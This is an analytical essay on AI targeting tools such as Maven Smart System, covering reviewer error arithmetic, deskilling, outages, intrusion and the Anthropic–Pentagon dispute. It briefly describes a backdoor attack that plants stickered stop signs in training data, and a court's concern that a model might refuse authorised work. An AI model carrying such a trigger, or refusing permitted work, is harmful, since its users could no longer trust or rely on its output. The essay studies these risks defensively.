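The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement that Today in the Markets carried, it described the system as a database that analysts used to verify targets already identified, and said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and collateral damage expected for each one. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds are probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders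 accepted.

The statement doesn't specify a review time, and a 20-second look could satisfy a rule that requires an individual assessment. Logs of when officers opened and approved each file would help show whether they hurried, but none are public. If they did hurry, the remedy is more review time. But if commanders had decided to accept a low level of confidence, slower reviewers applying the same standard would have approved many of the same targets.

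### Two reviewers at one screen

Suppose 200 of a tool's 10,000 recommendations are wrong. A team of reviewers that catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 40 through, and a team that catches 40 per cent lets 120 through. If neither team rejects any correct recommendations, the first approves 98.4 per cent of the total and the second 99.2 per cent, so a commander would struggle to tell them apart by their approval rates.

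Real reviewers will also refuse some correct recommendations. If the careful team refuses 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones, it makes 294 mistaken refusals and 160 justified ones. Anyone who investigates the refusals will find that most were mistaken, and may press the team to stop obstructing the work. Reviewers need the authority to refuse even if they often turn out to have been too cautious.

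A second reviewer who also catches 80 per cent, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would catch 32 of the 40 remaining errors and leave eight. But if 30 of the 200 errors are in the record itself, so that everything on the screen supports them, two people using only that screen will both miss all 30.

| Errors each reviewer catches | Errors left by one reviewer | By two with independent mistakes | By two sharing a screen |
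|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 8 | 31 |
| 40% | 120 | 72 | 78 |

Adding a third or a tenth reviewer at the same screen would never reduce the number below 30. More generally, if each reviewer misses a share m of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 0.2, this gives 4 per cent when the misses are unrelated and 20 per cent when they coincide completely, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. In the careful team's example, ρ is about 0.7. Sharing a screen does less harm to the careless team only because that team misses so many visible errors anyway. The careful team would gain most by giving its second reviewer a different source, such as a fresh image without the tool's label.

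A more accurate tool can make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts a tool's wrong recommendations from 200 to 50, but reviewers relax and catch 40 per cent of them instead of 80. The number of errors that reach a strike then falls by only a quarter, from 40 to 30, although the tool makes three-quarters fewer errors.

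### Loss of skill

Reviewers learn to recognise a bad target largely by building targets themselves. An analyst who has spent months comparing images by hand knows that a barracks usually has a parade ground and that a school often doesn't have a guard post. When software does the comparison, new analysts get less of this practice.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode operators' ability to make complex assessments on their own. Dobos and colleagues discuss a related worry, moral deskilling, in which people who no longer make hard ethical decisions lose the capacity to make them. Both works argue that such losses could happen, but neither measures them in a headquarters. Some evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies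 without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

Military postings speed up the loss of manual skill. If a third of a cell's analysts leave each year and every new arrival has only worked with the tool, 30 per cent of the analysts who once did the job by hand will remain after three years, and 13 per cent after five. They will also be out of practice.

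Trusting a tool too much leaves fewer people able to correct it. Models learn from the false labels that overly trusting reviewers approve, and new analysts may have learned what a launcher looks like from the model's labels. Those analysts are no longer a fully independent check, even with a raw image and plenty of time. One precaution is for each analyst to prepare a few targets by hand every month from the original images and reports. This would maintain their skill, and the results could serve as a blind test of the record. The work needs a fixed place in the schedule because a busy commander will be tempted to use those hours for something else.

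### Ways to improve the check

CSET recommends certifying units regularly and requiring operators involved in lethal operations to pass examinations for a qualification suited to their role. It also recommends that each unit appoint a responsible-AI officer to record flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to higher authority, much as the services already do with accidents. The examinations should include plausible but wrong recommendations, since otherwise a candidate could pass just by knowing how to operate the tool. Qualification improves skill and may give a junior analyst the confidence to object, but it doesn't supply missing information or give operators more time.

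Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, so the over-reliance those experiments measured may be lower than in a headquarters where the label is already on the map. In a targeting cell, an analyst would write down what the building in an image seems to be before seeing the tool's entry. At ten minutes each, 10,000 of these judgements would take almost 1,700 hours. A headquarters short of staff could reserve this step for fixed sites near civilians and a random sample of the rest.

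Displaying uncertainty takes less effort, but it only helps if reviewers know what to do about it. They can't tell from a score of 0.8 what to look for, but they can see from "building's use last checked in 2013" which evidence is missing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Even a clear warning is useful only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. The databases reportedly flagged the Minab entry as old, and commanders approved the target anyway.

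Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that testers insert among real recommendations, as airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. They let a headquarters estimate its reviewers' catch rate directly. If reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66 and 90 per cent. Seeding errors also keeps reviewers alert when genuine errors are rare. But the software must remove every seeded target before it can become an order or enter the permanent record, and a fault in that step could kill someone. Using a separate training queue at first would be safer, although reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder.

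Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations, and requiring operators to review each target carefully at every stage. They want the Pentagon to add such rules to its directive on autonomous weapons, which does not currently cover decision-support tools. Naming one person makes it harder for people to assume someone else checked. But if that person has only 90 seconds and one screen, they have the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe. The rule should therefore include a minimum review time or a limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

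A limit of six reviews an hour per person allows an average of at least ten minutes for each. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, one ten-minute review per target would take about seven people working eight-hour shifts, a modest number for a campaign of that size. But finding new evidence for an old entry can take far longer. Delay is also dangerous when a mobile launcher is about to fire, so the limit should be stricter for buildings that will still be there the next day than for such launchers.

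### Compared with people and spreadsheets

People also make mistakes without AI tools. Reviewers without AI missed the error behind the Belgrade strike, and the Australian trainees had trouble with cameras even with no labels on the screen. A fair test would compare staff using the tool with staff doing the same work without it, under the same pressure. None of the experiments above did that for a whole targeting process.

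There are good reasons to think a tool could spare civilians. An automatic no-strike check could have raised an alarm before the Kunduz strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, though critical of these systems, give a hypothetical example in which a target is about to move and the only available weapon has a larger blast radius. The software recalculates the expected harm to civilians in time for the commander and legal adviser to weigh it before the target escapes. Staff working by hand might have to rely on the old estimate or skip the calculation.

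A lower error rate can still mean more mistakes if the tool increases the number of strikes. Suppose staff with spreadsheets produce 1,000 recommendations, of which 3 per cent are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. Six mistakes get through, or 0.6 per cent. With the tool in the earlier example, 40 mistakes get through in 10,000 recommendations, which is 0.4 per cent but almost seven times as many mistakes. The tool reduces harm if the force would have struck 10,000 targets anyway, but increases it if the force would have stopped at 1,000.

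Shereshevsky considers this growth in scale a deeper risk than automation bias. He illustrates it by contrasting a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or process more. He and Yuval Shany suggest making up for the lost restraint with stricter rules for tool-assisted strikes, such as a presumption that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He acknowledges that such rules could encourage a defender to place more of its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without these tools.

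## Outages, attacks and supplier disputes

If a tool that only gives advice fails, staff lose its suggestions but still have their own maps, target lists and reports. In a headquarters that uses MSS as its record, they would lose those too. Officers might not know which targets a lawyer had already reviewed or which batteries had fired. They could go back to planning by hand, but with little of the information they need.

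The systems that MSS replaced would help only if they still run and someone still updates them. Even an up-to-date older database lacks whatever staff entered directly into MSS, such as approvals and damage assessments. Regularly saving a separate copy of the MSS data limits the loss. A copy saved every six hours could lack the latest work on as many as 85 targets when the system fails, based on the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day.

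### Lost connections

An edge node is a small server at a forward unit that holds a local copy of part of the record. The unit can read and edit this copy while its link to headquarters is down, and the node exchanges changes with the main system when the link returns. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that the CDAO was installing nodes linked to MSS at units supporting Central Command, with four more due within days or weeks. He stressed the fresh data the nodes would send to the rest of the command system but did not explain how units would use the nodes when cut off.

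The Pentagon still has to build the equipment he described for disconnected sites. These "data centers in a box" would draw up to one megawatt each and analyse drone footage and intercepted signals on the spot. They belong to a program called AI Arsenal, which also includes larger regional and national centres. Congress was still considering funding for the program in September, according to James Mazol, a senior research official whom Harper quoted.

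A unit that is cut off has to decide whether to act on its copy or wait. Suppose a type of launcher moves at random, on average every two hours. After six hours without contact, the probability that one is still where the map shows it is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. If a building has a 5 per cent chance of changing use each year, the chance that it changes in those six hours is about one in 30,000. The copy is therefore nearly useless for finding the launcher, but it is almost as accurate about the building as when contact was lost.

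But headquarters may have put the building on the no-strike list an hour ago, or sent a friendly patrol into it, and the node would not show either change. One solution is for permissions to expire sooner than descriptions. A unit might keep using its map of buildings for a week without contact, but its approval to strike one of them would lapse after two hours. The commander would need an exception to strike a launcher that is about to fire.

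Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that when a network splits, a system cannot both answer every request and guarantee that all copies of its data agree. Better engineering can make this choice rarer but can't remove it.

### Two units and one bridge

Reconciliation means combining the copies once the link returns. In an invented example, two units lose contact with headquarters and with each other. Both units' copies list a bridge as standing, with a load limit of 40 tonnes.

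| | Northern unit | Southern unit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Drone video from 09:50 today | A photograph from yesterday |
| Time of edit | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| Status it saves | Destroyed | Standing |
| Load limit it saves | 40 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

If the software keeps the latest edit, the record will show the bridge as standing, and a convoy may drive to a river it can't cross. If it combines the changes field by field, it will take "destroyed" from one unit and "20 tonnes" from the other, and the record will show a destroyed bridge that can carry 20 tonnes. Comparing when the evidence was gathered gives the right answer here, but only if both units recorded those times and the drone's clock was correct.

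Software can at least detect the conflict without relying on clocks. It counts each unit's edits to the entry, starting at (0, 0). The northern unit's version is (1, 0) and the southern unit's is (0, 1). One version can safely replace another only if it includes all of the other's edits, and neither does. If the southern unit had received the northern edit before making its own, its version would be (1, 1), and the software could accept it as a deliberate correction.

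A person then has to settle any conflicts that can't be resolved from the counts. If a day's outage leaves 1,000 conflicts and each takes two minutes, the work will take about 33 hours, so a headquarters needs rules that automatically resolve harmless differences such as spelling.

Some conflicts can't be settled afterwards. If the two units share a stock of ten missiles and each reserves eight while disconnected, the combined record will show minus six missiles, and one unit will have planned to use missiles that don't exist. The usual remedy is to allot five missiles to each unit in advance and assign each target to only one unit. This is less efficient, because one unit may run out while the other has missiles to spare.

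### Strikes on data centres

Early in Operation Epic Fury, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley cited these strikes to Congress in support of AI Arsenal but did not say whether they interrupted any American system. DefenseScoop, describing the March memo, reports that MSS has "associated commercial cloud enterprise infrastructure" but does not say where the servers are.

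Mazol said the department can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, so those in the Gulf were probably not being used for that. A strike on them could still affect a headquarters, because its logistics planners rely on data from ports, airlines and fuel suppliers, which rent commercial servers.

Continuously copying the record to a second site, beyond the range of the same missiles, protects it against an explosion. But the copying also transfers bad edits, so staff need older saved copies that later changes can't alter.

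### Intruders and false data

An enemy can put false information into a record without breaking into the system. A wooden decoy launcher can look real from above, and a ship's crew can report a false position by radio. The system will record the false information as received and may then base a recommendation on it.

An intruder with a stolen account can edit entries, and a few small edits may do more harm than deleting everything, because staff would notice an empty map at once. Suppose an intruder alters 20 of 10,000 entries, for example by removing hospitals from the no-strike list. If staff check 200 entries at random, they have a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20, and they would need to check about 1,400 for a 95 per cent chance. They would also have to compare the entries with a record the intruder couldn't change, such as an offline copy.

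Access control limits what an attacker can do with one stolen account. A fuel planner's account, for instance, should not be able to open the target list, and removing a site from the protected list should require two people. A log of every edit lets investigators find and reverse the changes made from a particular account.

Source checks apply to data that arrives by legitimate routes. A digital signature shows that a report came from a particular radar and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the radar detected a real aircraft, so staff also need other kinds of evidence, such as infrared images. For example, a wooden decoy launcher that looks real on camera may be too cold to pass for a real one in an infrared image.

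False data can still affect a model trained on it after the data has been removed from the record. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in 2017 how an attacker could plant mislabelled images of stop signs with a small sticker on them in a model's training data. The trained model recognised ordinary signs well but mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. Testers who used only ordinary pictures would have passed it. Developers can reduce this risk by checking where new data came from before training on it, and by recording which data went into each model so that they know which ones to retrain.

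### The Army's memo on its prototype

The Army found that a different command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), lacked some of these basic protections. The weapons and software maker Anduril was developing NGC2 with Palantir and others. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo citing "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the prototype as a "very high risk", BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported.

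Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, lists the memo's main findings. Any authorised user could access all the data, the system did not log what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. An enemy could have gained lasting, undetected access. Without a log, investigators couldn't have told which entries an intruder had changed, so they would have had to doubt all of them.

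The companies and the Army replied that the memo was out of date. Palantir said nobody had found a vulnerability in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the team had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had since turned on existing security features in its software that "were not part of that initial prototype", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

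Luckey's explanation is consistent with a quick repair, since turning on a feature takes less time than writing one. It also suggests that the memo accurately described what the Army had been testing. The prototype was working in a field test eight weeks after Anduril won the contract, and leaving out access controls is one way to work that fast. Leaving them out does little harm in a test with invented data, provided someone switches them on before anyone enters real orders.

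The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress considered withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reported that by August 2026 security teams were scanning new software continuously and Army Cyber Command had carried out its own assessments alongside the tests. The Army now plans to replace its older systems for fires, logistics and airspace with NGC2, Military Times (2026) reported. After that, a security fault in NGC2 could affect all three at once.

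### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A headquarters can also lose part of its software because the government and a supplier disagree. Anthropic makes Claude, the language model that read and summarised documents in MSS. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model permitted to run in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026).

*Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, summarises Anthropic's account of how its dispute with the Pentagon began. By that account, the Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then in September 2025 insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

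The Pentagon held that once it acquires a technology it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor should not dictate operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. He said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

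Neither exception seems to prevent Claude from summarising reports for an officer who approves each strike, which is how people describe its use in MSS. But in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The two sides thus disagree about both what the company still forbade and whether it should forbid anything.

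On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws, so two courts reviewed the matter.

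On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She noted that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply the technology days before the designation. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

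A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The company's motives did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

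The majority identified a problem for a headquarters. If a model declines to process a report overnight, the staff lose that function for the night, whatever the reason. Henderson's point also matters in practice, because staff can plan around a limit that the supplier has stated in advance. Removing Anthropic wouldn't solve the problem, since other companies also build refusals into their models.

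Lin's finding about access means a supplier has fewer ways to affect a model that is already on a classified network. Anthropic could not have altered Claude during an operation. It could have declined to provide the next version, leaving staff with a model that worked as before but gradually became outdated.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though the ruling does not stop the rest of the government from using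 it.

### Replacing Claude during a war

The Pentagon kept using Claude against Iran while it looked for a replacement. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Amodei had tried to withdraw it.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another is simple. Sources in a Reuters story, published by CNA as *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, expected more work. MSS contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology, and one source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

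Both can be right, because finding everything that relied on the old model's behavior takes longer than installing a new one. Suppose a workflow asks for a list of launchers in a report, and the old model always returned "none" when there were none. The new model returns "No launchers appear in this report." The next program treats anything except "none" as a sighting, so it puts a launcher on the map. Regression tests would catch this if someone had written a case for a report with no launchers.

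Public accounts differ on when the replacement was complete:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90 per cent of the work had moved, and all MSS work had moved "months ago" |
| 5 October | A Pentagon official | The department had stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 5 October | People familiar with the matter | The department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran |
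| By 13 October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief | The Pentagon had already replaced it, with no operational impact |
| 20 November | Emil Michael | The Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" |

Michael's September remarks come from Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Both October 5 claims come from a BBC report that MyJoyOnline ran as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Sankar's claim comes from Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The accounts are compatible if the late use of Claude was outside MSS, but the BBC's sources also described Claude as embedded in MSS. Lauren Kahn of CSET took the delay as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

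Michael said that MSS users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Neither remark shows how often each model drops a caveat from a summary. Sankar's claim of no operational impact comes from Palantir, which had to make the change. The company could support the claim by publishing how often analysts corrected summaries before and after the change.

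Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Keeping several ready makes it easier to cope with losing one, but it also multiplies the testing. Running 200 prompts on three models makes 600 combinations to check, and each new version of a model adds another 200. A command could keep a tested spare model for the few functions it can't do without and accept an interruption in the rest.

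### What the department owns

Claude was one component of MSS, but replacing Palantir would mean moving the record itself. Google's departure in 2018 is a poor guide to that move, because Project Maven was then a young effort to label drone video.

As the Marine Corps and Stanley describe MSS, the department owns the data and licenses the software. In a typical arrangement of this kind, the parts would be unequally hard to move:

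| Part | Who usually controls it | What moving it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Entries and source data | The customer | Exporting them in a format that other software can read |
| Links between entries | The customer owns the content, but the supplier's software gives it structure | Rebuilding the relations, such as which launcher belongs to which battery |
| Workflows and apps | Staff design them on the supplier's product | Writing them again |
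| Connections to other systems | Divided between the owners of the two systems | Reconnecting and testing every feed |
| Language models | Their developers, who license them | Changing the prompts and testing the results |

A command could test how much of this would remain usable after a change of supplier. It could export one day's record, give it to engineers from another company, and ask them 50 questions that an officer might ask, such as who approved a strike and on what evidence. If they can answer only 20, the department owns the data but depends on Palantir to read it.

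Virginia Burger, a defence analyst at POGO, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status makes MSS as permanent as a Pentagon program can be. That permanence helps during a war, when replacing the whole platform would be far riskier than replacing a model. But it weakens the Pentagon's position in any future dispute with Palantir over price or terms of use. The Pentagon could threaten to leave Anthropic because other companies sold similar models, but it would need a tested way to move its record before it could credibly threaten to leave Palantir.

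### Working without the tool

Whatever the cause of a failure, staff need a way to keep working until the tool returns. A fallback exercise should start by switching MSS off without warning, since staff will not be able to print the target list once a real failure has happened. They would need dated offline copies of the no-strike list, friendly positions, current orders and ammunition stocks, and a radio or telephone procedure for passing fire orders. They would also need a rule about who declares the tool unusable, which is much harder to decide when the tool still works but an officer suspects that somebody has altered the entries than when it has stopped working completely.

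Staff who lose the system can't expect to keep up the same pace. In Probasco's study, about 20 people with MSS could match a cell that had once used more than 2,000. If manual output were proportional to the number of people, those 20 would manage about 1 per cent of their usual work without it, or one target a day instead of 100. This is only a rough guide, but it means a commander has to decide in advance which few tasks will continue. Warning friendly forces of an attack should probably come before striking warehouses.

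The exercise should continue until the tool is back in use and the staff have entered every decision they made on paper. Evaluators could then count the protected sites the staff missed, the orders that never arrived and the entries that are still wrong a day later.

The Army's 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions stress-tested NGC2 in "contested environments" during training events called Ivy Sting, Ivy Mass and Lightning Surge, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Such tests help to show whether a tool keeps working under pressure. To find out whether the staff could manage without it, an evaluator would have to turn it off for so long that they could not reasonably wait for it to come back.

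## What live operations show about performance and responsibility

Officials have said a good deal about how many targets American forces struck with MSS and how quickly, but they have published almost nothing about how many of those targets were wrong. The best-known figures also measure different things, and two of them turned into stronger claims as people repeated them.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
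|---|---|---|
| 20 people do the work of 2,000 | Probasco, August 2024 | Staff in a targeting cell in exercises, against a wartime cell in 2003 |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | CSIS | Targets struck on the first day of Epic Fury |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, May and September 2026 | Targets struck in the campaign |
| "Days into seconds" | Admiral Brad Cooper, 11 March 2026 | Unnamed processes |
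| "Weeks to hours" | Stanley, May 2026 | Time to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region |

### Where the figures come from

Probasco gave no reference for her comparison of 20 people with more than 2,000. She wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps could match the 2003 cell's performance, which might mean its speed, output or accuracy. Some of the more than 2,000 people may have supported that cell from elsewhere. The 20 do not include the engineers and image labellers who worked on MSS.

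In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel". The corps had shown this ability in exercises, though the wording suggests wartime output. Even if the fair comparison were 20 people against 200, the reduction in staff would be large. But headcounts don't measure whether the smaller cell chose its targets as well as the larger staff did.

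Army leaders now want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote on X that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Two months later Stanley told Congress that his teams had helped compress "targeting timelines from days into seconds", omitting Cooper's qualifiers "can" and "sometimes". In the same statement he said the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. Going from a day to a second is an 86,400-fold reduction, compared with 168-fold for a week to an hour. The claims are compatible if the seconds refer to one step, such as a search, and the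 hours to agreeing a plan among several staffs.

Officials involved in the inquiry into Minab told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that MSS condensed much of that work into several minutes. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

Speeding up one step shortens the whole process by at most the time that step used to take. If a planned strike takes 72 hours and the list accounts for four of them, cutting that to four minutes makes the step 60 times faster, but the whole process still takes about 68 hours, or about 5 per cent less.

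### The arithmetic of the campaign

Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means about 342 a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. This is the average gap between strikes and not the time staff had to review each target. A factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build, because it builds many at once. The same relation holds for targets:

targets under review = targets struck per day × days each spends under review.

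At 342 targets a day, forces would strike one every 4.2 minutes on average, however long each review took. Staff would be reviewing two or three targets at any moment if each review took ten minutes, and about 1,030 if each took three days.

The pace also varied around that average. Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, or one every 86 seconds. That leaves roughly 12,000 for the other 37 days, about 324 a day. Planners had chosen the first day's targets in advance, so the peak depended on how many missiles and aircraft were ready as well as on how fast anyone processed a target.

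CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, which implies an earlier limit of around 100 a day. That is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the American-led air command counted nearly 20,000 aim points struck in about 30 days, or some 660 a day. The comparison is inexact because one target can have several aim points and most of the 2003 strikes supported troops on the ground. Still, a large air force could hit hundreds of places a day without MSS, so the tenfold increase probably refers to something narrower, such as how many targets a staff of a given size could process.

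MSS contributed only the difference between what the force did and what it would have done without the tool. The number of strikes also depended on munitions, crews, Iranian air defences and a target list that analysts had built over decades. If the force had enough weapons for only 342 targets a day, faster staff work would have saved labour but added no strikes.

### Missing measures

Five other measures would be more useful for judging the tool, and none of them appears to be public:

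- Wrong nominations: the share of proposed targets that turn out to be something else, whether or not anyone strikes them.
- Overrides: how often people reject or change a recommendation, and why.
- Strikes called off: approved strikes that someone stopped in time. Airlines study near misses because accidents are too rare to learn from quickly, and a headquarters could do the same.
- Civilian harm per strike: deaths, injuries and damage, with the type of target and weapon.
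- A comparison without the tool: the same work done by older methods.

The fourth would be hard for outsiders to calculate from the public figures for civilian deaths. Ansari (2026), a Democratic member of the House, cited a count by the monitoring group Human Rights Activists in Iran of at least 1,701 civilians killed between 28 February and 7 April. American forces struck the 13,000 targets in almost exactly the same period, which gives about 13 deaths per 100 targets. Ansari attributed the deaths to American action, but a letter from the Office of Senator Luján (2026) gives a similar total for the joint war with Israel. If the count includes victims of Israeli strikes, the American rate is lower. It could also be higher, because the group was still reviewing at least 700 more reported deaths. Even an exact rate would not separate deaths caused by bad recommendations from deaths that commanders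 foresaw and accepted.

Comparing error rates with and without the tool would require a large sample, because the worst mistakes are rare. If one method led to wrong strikes on 0.6 per cent of targets and another on 0.4 per cent, a standard statistical test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference only with about 19,500 targets per method, more than the 13,000 in the whole campaign. Wrong nominations are probably more common, so they would be easier to compare. About 3,800 targets per method would be enough to detect a fall from 3 to 2 per cent. Two teams could work through past cases away from live operations, one with MSS and one with the older tools.

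The best-known accuracy figures for Maven cover only its vision software. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for the XVIII Airborne Corps' analysts. It did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Developers have had more than two years to improve the models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the models' performance in 2026.

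Palantir may now hold some of the missing data. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that, after Minab, the company added a function to MSS that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people may have overlooked. It has already found some anomalies. If analysts confirmed which anomalies were real, they could divide that number by the number of targets checked to get a first estimate of how often a reviewed target still contains a fault.

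### Battle damage assessment

Most data on outcomes has to come from battle damage assessment, whose later stages are slow. A single image may show physical damage, such as a collapsed roof. Functional damage, such as a radar that has stopped transmitting, is harder to see. Judging the effect on a larger system, such as a city's air defences, can take weeks.

Strike assessment easily falls behind in a fast campaign. At the Iran campaign's pace, a team able to assess 250 strikes a day would be about 3,500 strikes behind after 38 days. It would sensibly begin with targets that might need a second strike, so a storage building that collapsed in the first strike could wait a long time. Any early tally of results would then include few of the old fixed sites, where outdated entries are most likely to mislead.

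Analysts also mostly observe from a distance. An overhead image can show holes in a roof but not who was underneath. Hospital staff, relatives and local journalists can often identify those people if asked. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and other House Democrats asked in a letter of 12 March whether the Pentagon had set up channels for civilians to report harm, and whether these worked in Persian and Kurdish.

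Probasco lists storing the assessments among the uses of MSS, so the tool's records become part of the evidence used to evaluate it. An analyst who has just read in the entry that a building was a barracks may record "barracks destroyed" even if it was something else. To test for this, a command could have assessors review a sample of strikes using images and outside reports, without seeing the entry.

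An independent list of incidents can help estimate how many incidents nobody recorded. Say the military records 20 incidents of civilian harm, a monitoring group records 50, and ten are on both lists. The group has found half of the military's cases. If it has also found half of all cases, there were about 100, and 40 are on neither list. Real lists tend to overlap on the largest incidents, so the true total would probably be higher.

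### What the law requires

Jacobs and her colleagues named three duties under the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take feasible precautions requires forces to do what is practicable in the circumstances to verify a target and limit harm, for example by choosing a smaller weapon or a different hour.

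A mistake about distinction also undermines the proportionality judgement. If an entry describes a school as a barracks, software that estimates civilian harm may return a figure near zero. An officer who weighs that figure against the military advantage can reason correctly and still approve an unlawful result.

The tool has most effect on what counts as feasible. It can quickly search more than 150 data feeds, which may make once impractical checks easy, so a force that has it arguably has to check more. A commander could argue that commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them, and that an analyst's note in an unconnected system was not available. This defence is stronger for the commander than for the government whose agencies kept the systems apart, and it doesn't help a commander who saw a warning and overrode it.

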